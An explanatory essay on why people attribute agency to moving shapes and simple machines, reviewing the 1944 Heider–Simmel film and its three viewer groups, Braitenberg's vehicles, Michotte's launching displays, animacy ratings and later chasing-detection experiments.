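# Attributing agency to simple mechanisms: the Heider–Simmel film and Braitenberg's vehicles

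## What it means to attribute agency to a moving thing

People often talk about a moving object as if it were acting for reasons of its own, even when they know that it is a cardboard shape or a simple machine. Two demonstrations, forty years apart, show how little it takes to prompt this habit. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. Nearly all the viewers described living beings, mostly people, who fight, hide and chase one another. In *Vehicles* (1984), Valentino Braitenberg asked readers to imagine robots with little inside them except wires connecting sensors to the motors that drive the wheels. One robot veers away from a lamp, while another turns toward the lamp and hits it at speed. Braitenberg supposed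 that anyone watching would call the first a coward and the second aggressive.

Fritz Heider (1896–1988) was an Austrian psychologist who taught at Smith College in Massachusetts from 1930 and later wrote *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*, a classic on how people understand each other's behaviour. Marianne Simmel (1923–2010) came to the United States as a refugee from Germany in 1940. She was Heider's student at Smith and about twenty years old when they made the film. She later took a doctorate at Harvard, taught psychology at Brandeis University and then left academic life for textile design (Cape Cod Modern House Trust, *In Memoriam*). Braitenberg (1926–2011) was an Italian neuroscientist and one of the first directors of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen. He spent most of his working life on the anatomy of real brains. In *Valentino Braitenberg*,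 Negrello (2013) listed this work at length and added that he had also "invented robot psychology".

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals rather than merely be moved. A mouse crossing a yard has agency and a leaf blowing across it does not, though both may follow much the same path. A mechanism is the set of parts inside a system together with the way those parts produce its movements or outputs. The parts are nerves and muscles in the mouse, and sensors, wires and motors in one of Braitenberg's vehicles. An observer usually sees the path and none of the parts, and so has to attribute agency to the moving thing. To attribute is to ascribe a cause, goal, feeling or trait to what one observes.

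Heider developed a theory of attribution long before he made the film. Malle and Ickes (2000) explain in *Fritz Heider* that his 1920 dissertation asked how people get from sensations to objects. A ticking watch sets the air vibrating and the air moves the eardrum, yet the listener hears a watch. Heider called this step from effects back to the thing responsible for them attribution. The 1944 paper applies the idea to movement. When one shape travels behind another without touching it, the front shape could be leading or the rear shape could be chasing, and what viewers see depends on which shape they take to be the origin of the movement. Heider and Simmel warned in a footnote that the word "attribution" makes the process sound more intellectual than it is, because viewers do not first perceive bare motion and then assign it a source. Attribution in this sense does not imply error, since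 the thing perceived is usually there.

Anthropomorphism is describing something non-human in terms that fit human minds. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* (Airenti, 2018) defines it more narrowly as the attribution of human mental states or feelings to non-humans, but the looser definition is useful because it leaves open whether the speaker means the description literally. Over-attribution is the error of ascribing to a system more inner machinery or mental life than it has. Either can occur without the other. Someone who calls a computer stubborn as a joke anthropomorphises without over-attributing. Crediting a robot that contains two wires with a stored map of the room is over-attribution, though a stored map is not an especially human trait.

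### Four claims about one movement

A three-year-old girl who watched a film much like Heider and Simmel's said that the daddy was chasing the little one, did not catch him, and so "got mad and broke the house". Torabian and Grossman (2023) quote her in *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on such films. She makes several claims about a shape on a screen, and some imply much more than others about what is inside it.

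The least an observer can claim is that the thing is alive. Animacy is the property of being alive or looking alive, and a shape needs to move very little to look alive. (Torabian and Grossman use the word more strictly, for the judgment that psychological reasoning suits the thing at all.) A shape that starts from rest with nothing pushing it, or that changes speed or turns aside before it reaches a barrier, tends to seem animate. A shape that drifts steadily, or changes course only when something hits it, generally does not. Braitenberg's first vehicle has one sensor and one motor, and he expected an observer to call it alive because nobody has seen "a particle of dead matter move around quite like that", a line quoted in Brown University's course notes, *Braitenberg's "Vehicles"*.

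Saying that the thing has a goal is a stronger claim. The observer expects it to end up in a particular place and to adjust its route, going round a wall if there is one and straight if there isn't. They can expect this without assuming that the thing has a mind, but attributing beliefs or feelings to it does assume one. A belief can be false. If a triangle searches an empty house because it thinks the disc is still inside, we can't describe its mistake by listing only goals and walls. The girl's "got mad" is also a claim of this kind, since anger is a state of the shape distinct from where it is heading.

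The strongest claim is that the thing is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that thing. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a step beyond attributing mental states. The distinction makes sense because one can usefully say that a chess program believes its queen is in danger while doubting that the program experiences anything.

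A person can claim that something is alive and heading for a goal without making the stronger claim that it has opinions, feelings or experiences. For example, a student watching a bacterium swim toward sugar under a microscope can think that it is alive and heading for the sugar, yet may find it absurd to say that it has an opinion about where the sugar is, likes sugar, or experiences the swim.

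Young infants may be able to attribute goals to a moving thing but not yet beliefs or desires. Torabian and Grossman describe an experiment in which three-month-olds watched a self-moving box repeatedly approach a cone. When the box then approached a new object, the infants' interest rose, as expected if they had taken the cone to be the box's goal. On one influential account, children in their first year understand actions only in terms of goals, physical obstacles and efficient routes, and start to reason about beliefs and desires later. Recent experiments challenge that timing. Psychologists used to think children understood false belief at about three and a half, but newer studies have found signs of belief-tracking at thirteen months and even at ten. If those results hold, infants still seem to recognize goals before beliefs, but the gap is short.

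The four claims are only roughly ordered, since a furnace with a thermostat has a goal in the engineer's sense, a temperature toward which it keeps correcting, but nobody thinks it is alive. Mostly, though, each claim requires more to be present inside the thing than the previous one did, and Braitenberg's commentary moves quickly to the more demanding claims. By the third chapter, after only modest additions to the wiring, he tells readers that they cannot help granting a vehicle "VALUES" and "KNOWLEDGE", according to excerpts in University of Sussex course notes. Heider and Simmel's viewers also went well beyond life and goals, attributing fear and rage to the shapes. But none of the ten questions that Heider and Simmel asked their main group was about consciousness, so the film is poor evidence on whether anyone attributes consciousness to a triangle.

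### Saying it and believing it

A viewer who says the triangle "wants to get out" may believe that it does, or may simply be using the quickest way to say where it is going. Heider and Simmel used such language themselves. Their list of scenes has the large triangle fighting, chasing and seeming to "try to get out of the house", and they explained that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated and too hard to follow. They had made the film out of cardboard, so they can hardly have thought that the triangle had wishes.

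It is also hard to tell from the viewers' words whether they believed the shapes were agents. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms but near the end wrote "He" for the large triangle, which Heider and Simmel marked with an exclamatory "sic". The slip may have revealed a belief, or it may have been only a habit of English pronouns. Another student wrote an elaborate romance about the shapes but paused in the middle to ask whether the triangle's door ought to be called a line, which suggests the student had not lost track of what was on the screen. The 36 students in the main experiment were told to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked questions such as what kind of person the big triangle was. Their answers show how fluently and uniformly people can describe shapes as persons when asked to, but not whether anyone believed the description.

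Airenti argues that anthropomorphism is a way of interacting with things and does not depend on beliefs about them. Adults scold a car that will not start or curse a door that sticks, even though they know that neither has a mental life, and at other times they treat both as plain objects. When they scold the car, they put it in the place usually reserved for another person. Airenti's criticism of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget matters for every study that relies on asking people questions. Piaget asked children whether the sun moves, and a six-year-old told him that it follows people when they walk. Piaget then asked which of two people it would follow if they walked in opposite directions. He knew that such questions led children to state beliefs about things they had probably never thought about. A questionnaire about a triangle's character could lead adults to do the same.

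Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, suggests in Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me* that perceiving a mind in a thing "may not be mere metaphor". He cites brain scans in which thinking about certain objects engaged the same regions as working out what other people have in mind. His suggestion seems right, and it rules out the view that all such talk is a dead figure of speech, like the legs of a table. But it doesn't show that people believe these things have minds. A reader who works out why a character in a novel lied is presumably also reasoning in earnest about a mind, without supposing that the character exists. Much of what people say about triangles and vehicles probably falls between mere metaphor and literal belief.

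People also ascribe mental states to far more capable machines without believing the machines have them. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which people consistently ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. Such descriptions are therefore weak evidence of belief. The evidence is stronger when the speaker avoided a plain alternative, and stronger still when the speaker acts on the description, by predicting what the machine will do next or by hesitating to switch it off. Asking whether the speaker means it literally also helps, though Piaget's work with children is a reason to treat the answer with caution.

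### What lies behind the movement

The same path across a screen could come from an animator who planned it, a mechanism that produced it on the spot, or a living creature. A viewer may be unable to tell which, but what we can prove from the viewer's description depends greatly on the cause.

The film was probably made by two people. Heider planned the action, and the Orphan Film Symposium guesses, on the slender evidence of her later textile designs, that Simmel animated it by moving the cut-outs a short distance on a glass plate between exposures. Malle and Ickes point to Heider's recollection in his autobiography that he thought of the small triangle and the disc as "a pair of lovers or friends" and of the large triangle as a bully intruding on them. They infer that the students understood a story Heider was telling in an unusual medium, rather than freely projecting motives onto neutral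 shapes.

This is an important correction to the usual account of the experiment, but it can't be the full explanation. Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to 44 students, and all but two still described human actions. Their stories varied widely (in one, the large triangle is a prisoner and the disc has come to kill him), and nobody had planned any of them. So viewers see agents in movements that nobody meant to carry a message, even if the reversed film kept much of the original's careful timing.

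However one interprets the film, the large triangle is a piece of cardboard with no mechanism of its own. It moves like a bully because Heider, who understood bullies, decided where it should go. A viewer who sincerely believed the triangle was angry would be over-attributing, but that error would not show how people judge mechanisms, because the intelligence behind the movement was Heider's.

Living creatures raise the opposite difficulty. Heider and Simmel give the example of two animals running in file through high grass. If a rabbit is in front and a dog behind, the observer sees a chase; if a big rabbit is in front of a small one, the observer sees leading and following. Here there is a mechanism, and the attribution may well be correct, since dogs do chase rabbits for reasons of their own. But nobody can check the observer's description against a complete account of what goes on inside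 the dog. Airenti reports a study in which most participants credited dogs with the more complex emotions and only a few credited cows with them, and she attributes such differences to people's relations with the animals. This gives some reason to doubt the participants' judgments, but it doesn't establish how much a cow feels.

Braitenberg's vehicles avoid both problems. Nobody scripts a vehicle's path, which depends on where the lamps are as well as on the sensors and wires the builder chose, so the vehicle can behave in ways the builder did not plan. The builder still knows every part, and Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), a student exercise, quotes Braitenberg's reminder that the vehicles contain nothing "that we have not put there ourselves". This provides a ground truth, meaning a record of what is going on inside a system that is available because someone built or programmed it.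 Of the two demonstrations, only the vehicles can therefore show an observer attributing more to a mechanism than it contains. If an observer says that a vehicle with no memory remembers the lamp, anyone with the wiring diagram can check the claim.

Braitenberg's book has no real observers. Its vehicles were thought experiments, although Shalizi, in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, points out that all of them could be built and that engineers had made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s. The "you" who calls a vehicle a coward is an imagined reader who has just been told how it is wired. Heider and Simmel had 114 real viewers, but the shapes in their film had no internal mechanism for viewers to misjudge. To find out whether people credit a simple machine with more than it contains, someone has to build the machine and show it to people who have not seen the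 wiring. The Swarthmore exercise asked each student to do this on a small scale, with three simulated robots and three observers.

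## The 1944 film of moving shapes and what viewers wrote

Before 1944, psychologists studying how people perceive one another tended to ask volunteers what emotion lay behind a facial expression or gesture, then check whether the answer was correct. Heider and Simmel found the results disappointing, since people seemed to learn rather little from faces alone. The usual explanation was that "the situation" matters, but nobody had worked out which parts of it matter, or how. Heider and Simmel therefore made a film with a situation and no faces, and used it to find out which movements lead viewers to which descriptions.

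### How they made the film

Heider and Simmel cut the triangles and the disc out of cardboard and laid them on a horizontal sheet of translucent glass. A lamp lit the glass from above, and a mirror underneath reflected the image into the camera. Between exposures they moved some of the shapes a short distance, so they chose every speed, pause and change of direction in the film.

The film has twelve short scenes. The large triangle opens the door of the rectangle, which Heider and Simmel call the house, then goes in and shuts the door. The small triangle and the disc appear and move about near the door. The large triangle comes out toward the small one and they fight, while the disc goes into the house. The large triangle wins, follows the disc in, shuts the door and chases the disc around inside, while the small triangle moves along the outside wall toward the door. The small triangle opens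 the door, the disc comes out, and the two of them close the door again. The large triangle seems to try to get out and fail, while the other two circle the house and touch several times. It then opens the door, comes out and chases them twice around the house. The small triangle and the disc leave the picture, and the large triangle hits the walls of the house until they break.

Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" for convenience, so even their description of the film contains some of the interpretation they wanted to study.

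The 1944 paper gives the film's running time as about two and a half minutes, but the copies on the web in 2008 ran for 75 seconds (Orphan Film Symposium, 2008). Slowing the projector from 24 to 18 frames a second, a common classroom speed, would lengthen that only to 100 seconds. Either those copies are missing footage, or Heider and Simmel counted both of the showings that each audience saw. The Symposium thinks the second explanation is more likely, and two showings of 75 seconds do total exactly two and a half minutes. The discrepancy matters a little for comparing results, since speed affects how alive a shape looks and later researchers have shown the film, or remakes of it, at several lengths.

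### What the three groups wrote

The viewers were 114 undergraduate women at Smith College. Each saw the film twice before writing and could then take as long as she liked.

Heider and Simmel asked the first group, of 34 students, only to write down what happened in the picture. One student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described living things, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In the story Heider and Simmel chose as typical, a man has arranged to meet a girl and she arrives with another man. The men fight, and she slips into the room to get out of the way. The first man follows her in, the second lets her out, and the first is so blind with rage that he cannot open his own door.

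All 33 agreed that the triangles fight, that the large one is shut in and tries to get out, that it later chases the other two, and that the shapes move the door rather than the door moving them. This group is the study's only evidence of what people attribute to the shapes without prompting. The evidence is strong within its limits, but it comes from 34 students at one college, and people who have to write down what happened in a film may well turn it into a story.

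The second group, of 36, was the main experiment. These students had instructions to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and after the film they opened a sealed sheet of ten questions. The most common answers look like this:

| What the answer concerned | Most common kind of answer | Students out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the large triangle | Aggressive, mean, a bully | 35 (97%) |
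| Character of the small triangle | Brave, defiant, a fighter | 17 (47%) |
| Character of the disc | Fearful, timid, dependent | 27 (75%) |
| Sex of the disc | A girl or woman | 22 (61%) |
| Why the disc went into the house | To hide or find shelter | 33 (92%) |
| Why the triangles fought | Two men fighting over a woman | 18 (50%) |
| Why the large triangle broke the house | Anger that the others had escaped | 34 (94%) |

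These percentages do not measure spontaneous attribution, because everyone in the group was told to see the shapes as persons. The wording of the questions also encouraged this interpretation. "Why did the two triangles fight?" presupposes that they fought, and another question included the statement that the large triangle had tried to get out of the house. The 97% figure also groups "irritable", "possessive" and "villain" into one broad category.

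The figures can show how far people agree about character and motive once they have accepted the shapes as persons. Nobody told the students that the disc was afraid or female. The fear has an obvious source in the film, since the disc withdraws during the fight and never hits the large triangle. Heider and Simmel offer no such explanation for its sex, and the movements don't clearly suggest one. Students in the 1940s may have taken timidity and a romantic plot as signs that a character was female.

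Prompted and unprompted answers can be compared on one point, why the disc entered the house. Of the 14 students in the first group who gave a reason unprompted, 11 (79%) said it was hiding or running for shelter, one said it did not want to be with the large triangle, and two said the large triangle had pushed it in. In the second group, which was prompted, 92% said it was hiding. The second group's instructions may have made answers more uniform, but most of the students who gave a reason without them also said the disc was hiding.

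The students agreed less about the story. Eleven thought the large triangle attacked because that was its nature, and one of them described it as a witch trying to catch two children. Three said the triangles were fighting over the disc, but described no romance. Two said the small triangle and the disc had teased the large triangle, one said they wanted their house back, and one saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. Yet even those who thought the others had provoked the large triangle usually called it a bully. Heider and Simmel attributed this to the way it fights, because it keeps hitting the small triangle after the small triangle has stopped moving.

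### Which shape causes the movement

Heider and Simmel begin their explanation of these answers with the origin of a movement, their term for the shape that viewers take the movement to come from. When two shapes move, a viewer has to decide which one is responsible before she can say that one is hitting, dragging or hunting the other. Sometimes she can tell from the movements themselves, and sometimes only from the rest of the film.

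Hitting is the simplest case. The large triangle moves fast toward the small one and stops on contact, and at that moment the small triangle starts to move in the same direction. Viewers see a blow caused by the shape that moved first, and they have a very strong impression that energy has passed from one shape to the other. (The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte ran a long series of experiments on effects of this kind.) Heider and Simmel attribute the impression to the timing and closeness of the shapes, and probably also to the way the second movement continues the line of the first.

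When the large triangle closes the door, the two touch and move together, so neither the order of their movements nor anything else in the motion shows which is pushing. Every viewer nevertheless said that the triangle moved the door. The reason must lie in the rest of the film, where the triangles and the disc constantly move on their own and the door never does. Heider and Simmel argue that if the film had shown the door swinging freely and the triangle never moving alone, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle. They did not make a film to test this prediction.

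In the procession around the house, the small triangle and the disc go in front, with the large triangle behind, and the shapes do not touch. Almost everyone saw a chase, although viewers could have seen the first two leading the third. A chase fit what they had seen earlier, when the large triangle won a fight and was at odds with the other two.

One more pattern appears in the scene where the large triangle and the disc are shut in together. Several times, the triangle darts toward the disc, and the disc jumps to another corner before the triangle arrives. Again the shapes don't touch, but here they move in turn, and viewers treated the first mover as the cause, as they had with the blow.

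Even if viewers see the disc as moving by itself, the way it passes through a gap in the rectangle doesn't show whether it is hiding or looking for something. They have to use what the other shapes are doing, or what happens before and after. The large triangle goes in after the disc, and all nine viewers in the first group who gave a reason for this said it was pursuing the disc. Heider and Simmel think they got this from the next scene, in which the pursuit takes place. That may be right, but the students wrote after two complete showings, so their answers can't show whether the entry looked like pursuit as it happened or only when they thought back over it.

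Heider and Simmel argue that describing movements by motives is useful because motives last. They compare it to looking out of a moving train, where the changing views make sense only as views of a landscape that stays put. If viewers assume that the large triangle wants to catch the disc, they can connect its entry, several lunges and two laps of the house, which would otherwise seem unrelated.

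All of this rests on Heider and Simmel's own viewing of one film. They called their explanations of why viewers gave particular answers tentative and based on impressions, and they varied only whether the film ran forward or backward.

### The film in reverse

The third group, of 44 viewers, saw the film run backwards. Like the second group, they were told to see the shapes as people, but they answered only four of the ten questions: the three about character and the one asking for the whole story.

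Running the film backwards is a good test of the explanation, which predicts different results for different scenes. Reversal should swap cause and effect where viewers judge the cause by the order of movements, but it may leave the cause unchanged where they judge it by the rest of the film. When the blow was reversed, viewers saw the small triangle hit the large one, so cause and effect did swap. The scene in which the large triangle pushes the door shut became one in which it pulls the door open, so the triangle was the cause both times. In the scene with the darting and jumping, the disc now moves first, and three of the four students who interpreted the scene made the disc the active one, for instance by having it try to drive the triangle out. This result fits the prediction, though four students are very few.

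In the procession around the house, the large triangle is now in front. Only nine students said who was responsible for the movement. The four who said that the disc and the small triangle were chasing the large triangle had described it as a coward, a wrongdoer, timid or cautious. The other five said that the large triangle was leading the others. They described it as a bully, a dictator or a good businessman, and in several of their stories it was trying to sell or rent out its house. Heider and Simmel conclude that the viewer's idea of the characters determines how she interprets the ambiguous scene. The nine answers fit the opposite conclusion equally well, because a student who saw the large triangle running away could have decided for that reason that it was a coward.

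Heider and Simmel found these viewers' stories too varied to count and suspected that the viewers were projecting more of their own ideas onto the film. One student saw Man struggling with Evil and Fate while Woman kept disturbing his peace. Another saw a husband and wife arguing about their child, whom the father had sent to a room.

Viewers' accounts of the forward film agreed a good deal more than accounts of the reversed film, which supports Malle and Ickes's view that the students were following a story Heider had put there, not merely projecting their own onto the shapes. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The second group, which saw the film forward, answered questions that mentioned a fight, an escape attempt and a broken house. The reversed group wasn't asked these questions, so it had less help in arriving at a shared plot.

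A more serious limit is that the students who described human actions in the reversed film had been told to, and no group saw it backwards with the neutral instruction. The 1944 study therefore does not establish that people spontaneously see agents in the reversed film, and it gives even less support to the opposite claim. The Orphan Film Symposium caught that opposite claim, that the illusion of humanlikeness disappears when the film runs backwards, on a teaching website by Sara Kiesler, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

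Informal evidence also suggests that viewers attribute agency spontaneously. Jonathan Gottschall, a literary scholar who has shown the film to thousands of people in classes and lectures, reports in The Psychologist that audiences still see stories when it runs in reverse. He takes the variety of their stories as proof that viewers create the story by reflex rather than find it in the film. This is plausible for the reversed film, but it does not explain the agreement among viewers of the forward film.

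### Changing the shapes, the motion and the plot

Heider and Simmel pointed out that researchers could measure and vary the features of such a film without limit. In 1992, Diane Berry and colleagues used versions that disrupted the shapes' motion and form separately. Berry and Ken Springer did the same with children aged three, four and five in a 1993 study. Each child described one of four videos: the original, one with only the motion disrupted, one with only the shapes disrupted, or one with both disrupted. The children's use of human terms for the shapes depended on the patterns of motion, as adults' had.

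Form can still matter. In an abstract that the Symposium quotes, Elisabetta Zibetti, Elizabeth Hamilton and Charles Tijus found that people tell very different stories when only the shape and size of the figures change. These results are compatible if motion largely determines whether viewers see characters at all, and form helps determine which characters they see. The abstract's finding casts some doubt on one of the 1944 explanations, that the large triangle seemed strong mainly because it won the fight and less because of its size. The larger triangle also wins in the original film, so nobody can use the 1944 answers to separate the effect of size from the effect of winning.

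For decades, much of this research used the same black-and-white film, so the findings might have depended on some peculiarity of it. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020), in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, made 32 new colour films with various social plots and asked 66 people to write narratives about them. The viewers attributed social meaning without prompting, much as viewers of the original had, though the amount varied between people and between films. The basic effect is therefore not specific to the original film. But the new films all had social plots, so they cannot show how people describe moving shapes when nobody has planned a story.

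### Whether viewers still see people

Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, separated unprompted from prompted answers more carefully than most experiments do. They rebuilt the film as a two-minute computer animation. Twenty-seven people watched it on an ordinary screen, and another 26 watched it in a virtual-reality headset, where the triangles became tetrahedra and the disc a sphere. Everyone first watched it without guidance and said aloud what had happened. They then watched it again, this time encouraged to imagine the shapes as humans, and answered questions modelled on the 1944 list.

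The unprompted descriptions were noticeably less social. On a scale from 0 to 6 for social meaning, the screen group's descriptions averaged 2.2 after the first showing and 3.5 after the second, while the headset group's averaged 2.3 and 4.2. The share of the screen group's statements with no social content (for example, that the figures spin around) fell from 55% after the first showing to 26% after the second.

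Marañes and colleagues suggest that people who grew up with elaborate computer graphics expect more from an animation than three plain shapes, so they don't immediately see it as a story. The number of showings is at least as plausible an explanation. The 1944 students had seen the film twice before writing about it, whereas these viewers spoke after seeing it once. Some of the rise from the first description to the second must also come from familiarity, since the screen group mentioned 38% of the film's main events the first time and 51% the second. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of the prompt.

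The ranking of the characters has changed little. On seven-point scales, the screen group rated the large triangle the most powerful (5.8), followed by the small triangle (4.9) and the disc (2.5). They also rated the large triangle the least nice and the disc the nicest, whereas in an earlier study by Greenberg and Strickland the small triangle was rated nicest.

The main result, that virtual reality strengthens viewers' emotional connection with the shapes, has weaker support. It rests on the second descriptions, in which 40% of the headset group's relevant statements contained emotional terms, against 31% for the screen group. The scoring scheme classed "fighting" and "bullying" as emotional and "hiding" and "protecting" as cognitive, so a viewer who wrote mostly about the fight would score as more emotionally involved than one who wrote mostly about the disc's escape. A statement counted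 as relevant only if it contained an emotional or cognitive term, so when the share of one kind rises, the share of the other almost always falls. The headset group's lower score for cognitive terms is therefore not independent support.

Helmut Lück, a German historian of psychology, writes in a chapter of McElvenny and Ploder's *Holisms of communication* (2021) that replications in many countries confirmed the 1944 result for decades, but that since the 1990s more and more studies have found viewers referring to the shapes as shapes rather than as persons. He cites, among others, a German replication by Curci-Marino and colleagues, *Zur Personenwahrnehmung im Attributionsgeschehen* (2004). Lück says the reasons are unknown but mentions cartoons and computer games as a possible explanation.

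Counting the nouns viewers use may not show how much agency they see, though. Bowler and Thommen (2000), in *Attribution of mechanical and social causality to animated displays*, give "the big triangle looks confused" and "the triangle knew the way" as examples of what viewers of the film can say. Both sentences call the shape a triangle but credit it with a state of mind. A change from "the man" to "the triangle" could mean that people see less agency in the film, or only that they name the shapes more literally.

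Bowler and Thommen compared children with and without autism, in four groups of 11. Each child watched a 90-second version of the film once in silence and then described it aloud during a second showing. The autistic children used about as much mental-state language as the others, although leading theories of autism implied that they would use less. They less often mentioned one shape acting on another, as in hitting or chasing. Groups this small could have hidden a moderate difference in mental-state language, but the result is hard to reconcile with Kiesler's remark that virtually everyone except autistic children makes up a social plot.

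UC San Diego's *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, a class exercise, presents descriptions and stories from psychology students in 2025 alongside the 1944 responses. According to its commentary, the students' plots include bullying, domestic conflict and romantic drama but share much the same social dynamics. The exercise is an illustration rather than a replication, because psychology students may well have already heard of the film. The 1944 figures it displays, including the 97% for the large triangle's aggression, come from the group told to see the shapes as persons, so they do not show what people see unprompted.

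Several of these later projects also test whether a viewer's description is correct, a question Heider and Simmel deliberately left out. Marañes and colleagues used a scoring scheme by the psychologist Ami Klin in which part of the score depends on right answers about the plot, and their two groups got 50% and 53% of the possible points. The 32 films by Ratajska, Brown and Chabris became the basis of a multiple-choice test of social intelligence. Since the shapes have no motives, a right answer in such a test can only match the film-maker's plan or what most people see.

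## Whether agency is seen or concluded

Heider and Simmel believed that viewers see agency directly, but answers written after the film cannot show whether a student saw a chase or inferred one. According to Yale Scientific, Brian Scholl, a Yale psychologist whose laboratory has done much of the later work on this problem, asked himself, "What is it that I see, and what is it that I'm thinking about?"

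On the perceptual view, the visual system produces an impression of chasing much as it produces an impression of colour, quickly and involuntarily. On the judgement view, vision supplies only shapes, positions and speeds, and the viewer concludes from them, perhaps very fast, that one shape is chasing another. Thurman and Lu (2013) explain that some psychologists have attributed these impressions to specialised low-level visual processes because the impressions are so immediate and hard to resist.

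The two views differ on how knowledge, attention and small changes in the display should affect what viewers report. If chasing is perceptual, the impression should survive the viewer's knowledge that the shapes are only dots, just as the arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion make two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. A conclusion should weaken once the viewer learns that it is false. A red dot among green ones "pops out", so viewers find it about as quickly among fifty dots as among five. Chasing might pop out too if the impression is as basic as colour, but viewers would have to attend to two dots before concluding that one was chasing the other. Vision can also respond sharply to details of timing and angle that viewers could not name, whereas such details should affect a conclusion only if viewers notice them and think them relevant.

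These predictions distinguish seeing agency from concluding it less well than they seem to, because a well-practised conclusion can also be fast and hard to suppress. Adults had to learn to read, for example, yet they can hardly look at a printed word without reading it.

### One collision and one turning dot

Michotte published the classic evidence for the perceptual view in 1946. His launching display shows the same kind of blow as the 1944 film, but with only two small squares. The first stops when it reaches the second, which immediately moves off as if knocked away. Michotte made some of these displays by painting lines on a disc and turning it behind a slit, so nothing in the apparatus could strike anything. Viewers who knew this still saw a blow. When the second square moved off about a fifth of a second after the first arrived, viewers saw two separate movements.

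Both results fit the perceptual view, but the second is weaker evidence because anyone reasoning from real collisions would also expect a struck ball to move at once. Launching also gives an impression of cause without agency, since the second square looks pushed, which is nearly the opposite of looking alive.

In 2000 Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman tested how little it takes to make a shape look alive. They showed viewers a single dot that crossed an empty field and changed speed and direction once along the way. They asked viewers to think of the dots as particles under a microscope and to rate each one from 1 (definitely not alive) to 7 (definitely alive). Viewers gave higher ratings to dots that turned more sharply or sped up more. So a shape can seem alive without a second shape, a door or a plot.

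Viewers could have reached the same ratings by reasoning that nothing visible pushed the dot, so whatever turned it was probably inside it. The effect of surroundings fits this reasoning fairly well. Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that the environment and the way the dot interacts with it can strengthen or weaken the impression that the dot is alive. When a stationary rectangle stands exactly where the dot changes course, viewers tend not to see the turn as the dot's own doing. This happens even when the dot leaves at an angle that no real bounce would produce, which fits the judgement view slightly less well, though people may have only a loose idea of how things bounce.

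Tremoulet and Feldman also found that viewers called the dot alive under much the same conditions as they called its movement intentional. They concluded that seeing something as alive may require granting it some minimal mental capacity. If so, viewers who call a dot alive are claiming more than they seem to, at least when motion is their only evidence.

All of this evidence rests on ratings, and a person who has to rate sixty clips will look for something to base the ratings on. Benjamin van Buren and Scholl propose a check called the blindfold test, in which a second group reads descriptions of the clips instead of watching them. If readers produce the same pattern of ratings as viewers, the pattern need not come from vision. Tremoulet and Feldman found in 2000 that an oblong looks more alive when it points the way it is travelling. *Implied object direction from eye location enhances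 animacy ratings but not detection* (Kawabe, 2025) reports that this finding looks doubtful by the blindfold test, because van Buren and Scholl's results suggest that the effect comes from reasoning.

The blindfold test is better at raising doubt about whether viewers see agency than at settling the question. If people who only read a description give the same answers as viewers, this shows only that the viewers could have reasoned their way to the rating. They may still have seen the agency, just as someone looking at a ripe tomato sees its red even though someone who only reads that it is ripe will also say it is red.

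### A wolf with one rule

In *The psychophysics of chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) replaced ratings with tasks that people can pass or fail. In their displays, one disc, the "wolf", chases another, the "sheep", among discs that move at random. The discs can all look the same, so viewers can identify the wolf only by its movement.

The program moves the wolf by one rule. At each step, the wolf goes in some direction no more than a set angle to either side of the straight line to the sheep. Gao and colleagues call this angle "chasing subtlety". At 0° the wolf heads straight for the sheep. At 90° it may turn as far as sideways, and above 90° it sometimes moves away.

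If the program picks every permitted direction equally often, the wolf's average speed toward a stationary sheep is its own speed multiplied by sin θ / θ, where θ is the chasing subtlety in radians. The seven angles below are those that Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) used with the same rule in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*.

| Chasing subtlety | Directions open to the wolf | Average approach, as a share of its speed |
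|---|---|---|
| 0° | Straight at the sheep | 100% |
| 30° | A 60° wedge | 95% |
| 60° | A 120° wedge | 83% |
| 90° | A half circle | 64% |
| 120° | All but the rear 120° | 41% |
| 150° | All but the rear 60° | 19% |
| 180° | Any | 0% |

In Gao and colleagues' detection task, Find-the-Chase, people reported whether a display contained a chase. They did well when the wolf headed nearly straight for the sheep and much worse as its heading deviated further from that line. In the escape task, Don't-Get-Caught!, people controlled the sheep and had to identify the wolf and keep away from it. They escaped the most direct wolves because they could identify them. The wolves that deviated most barely approached the sheep. Those in between caught the most sheep, since they closed in fairly quickly without appearing to chase. Gao and colleagues call this stalking, a real pursuit that people cannot readily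 perceive.

Unlike the cardboard triangle in the 1944 film, the wolf disc moves by a known mechanism. Its program uses the direction of the sheep, a limit on how far the wolf can deviate from that direction, and random numbers. It has no plan, memory or appetite. An experimenter can therefore check the program to see whether a viewer is right that one disc is chasing another. By this test, viewers accurately identify wolves that head directly for the sheep but miss those that approach less directly.

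For viewers to see chasing, the wolf has to move toward the other disc, and it is not enough for the two discs to turn at about the same time. Varrier and colleagues tested this with a control adapted from the 2009 work. The wolf chased an invisible sheep, while a visible disc copied the sheep's path rotated by 180°. Whenever the sheep turned, both visible discs turned too, but the wolf was not heading for the visible one it appeared with. In ordinary chases, ratings moved toward "chasing" as the wolf pursued the sheep more directly, but in the control they moved slightly the other way.

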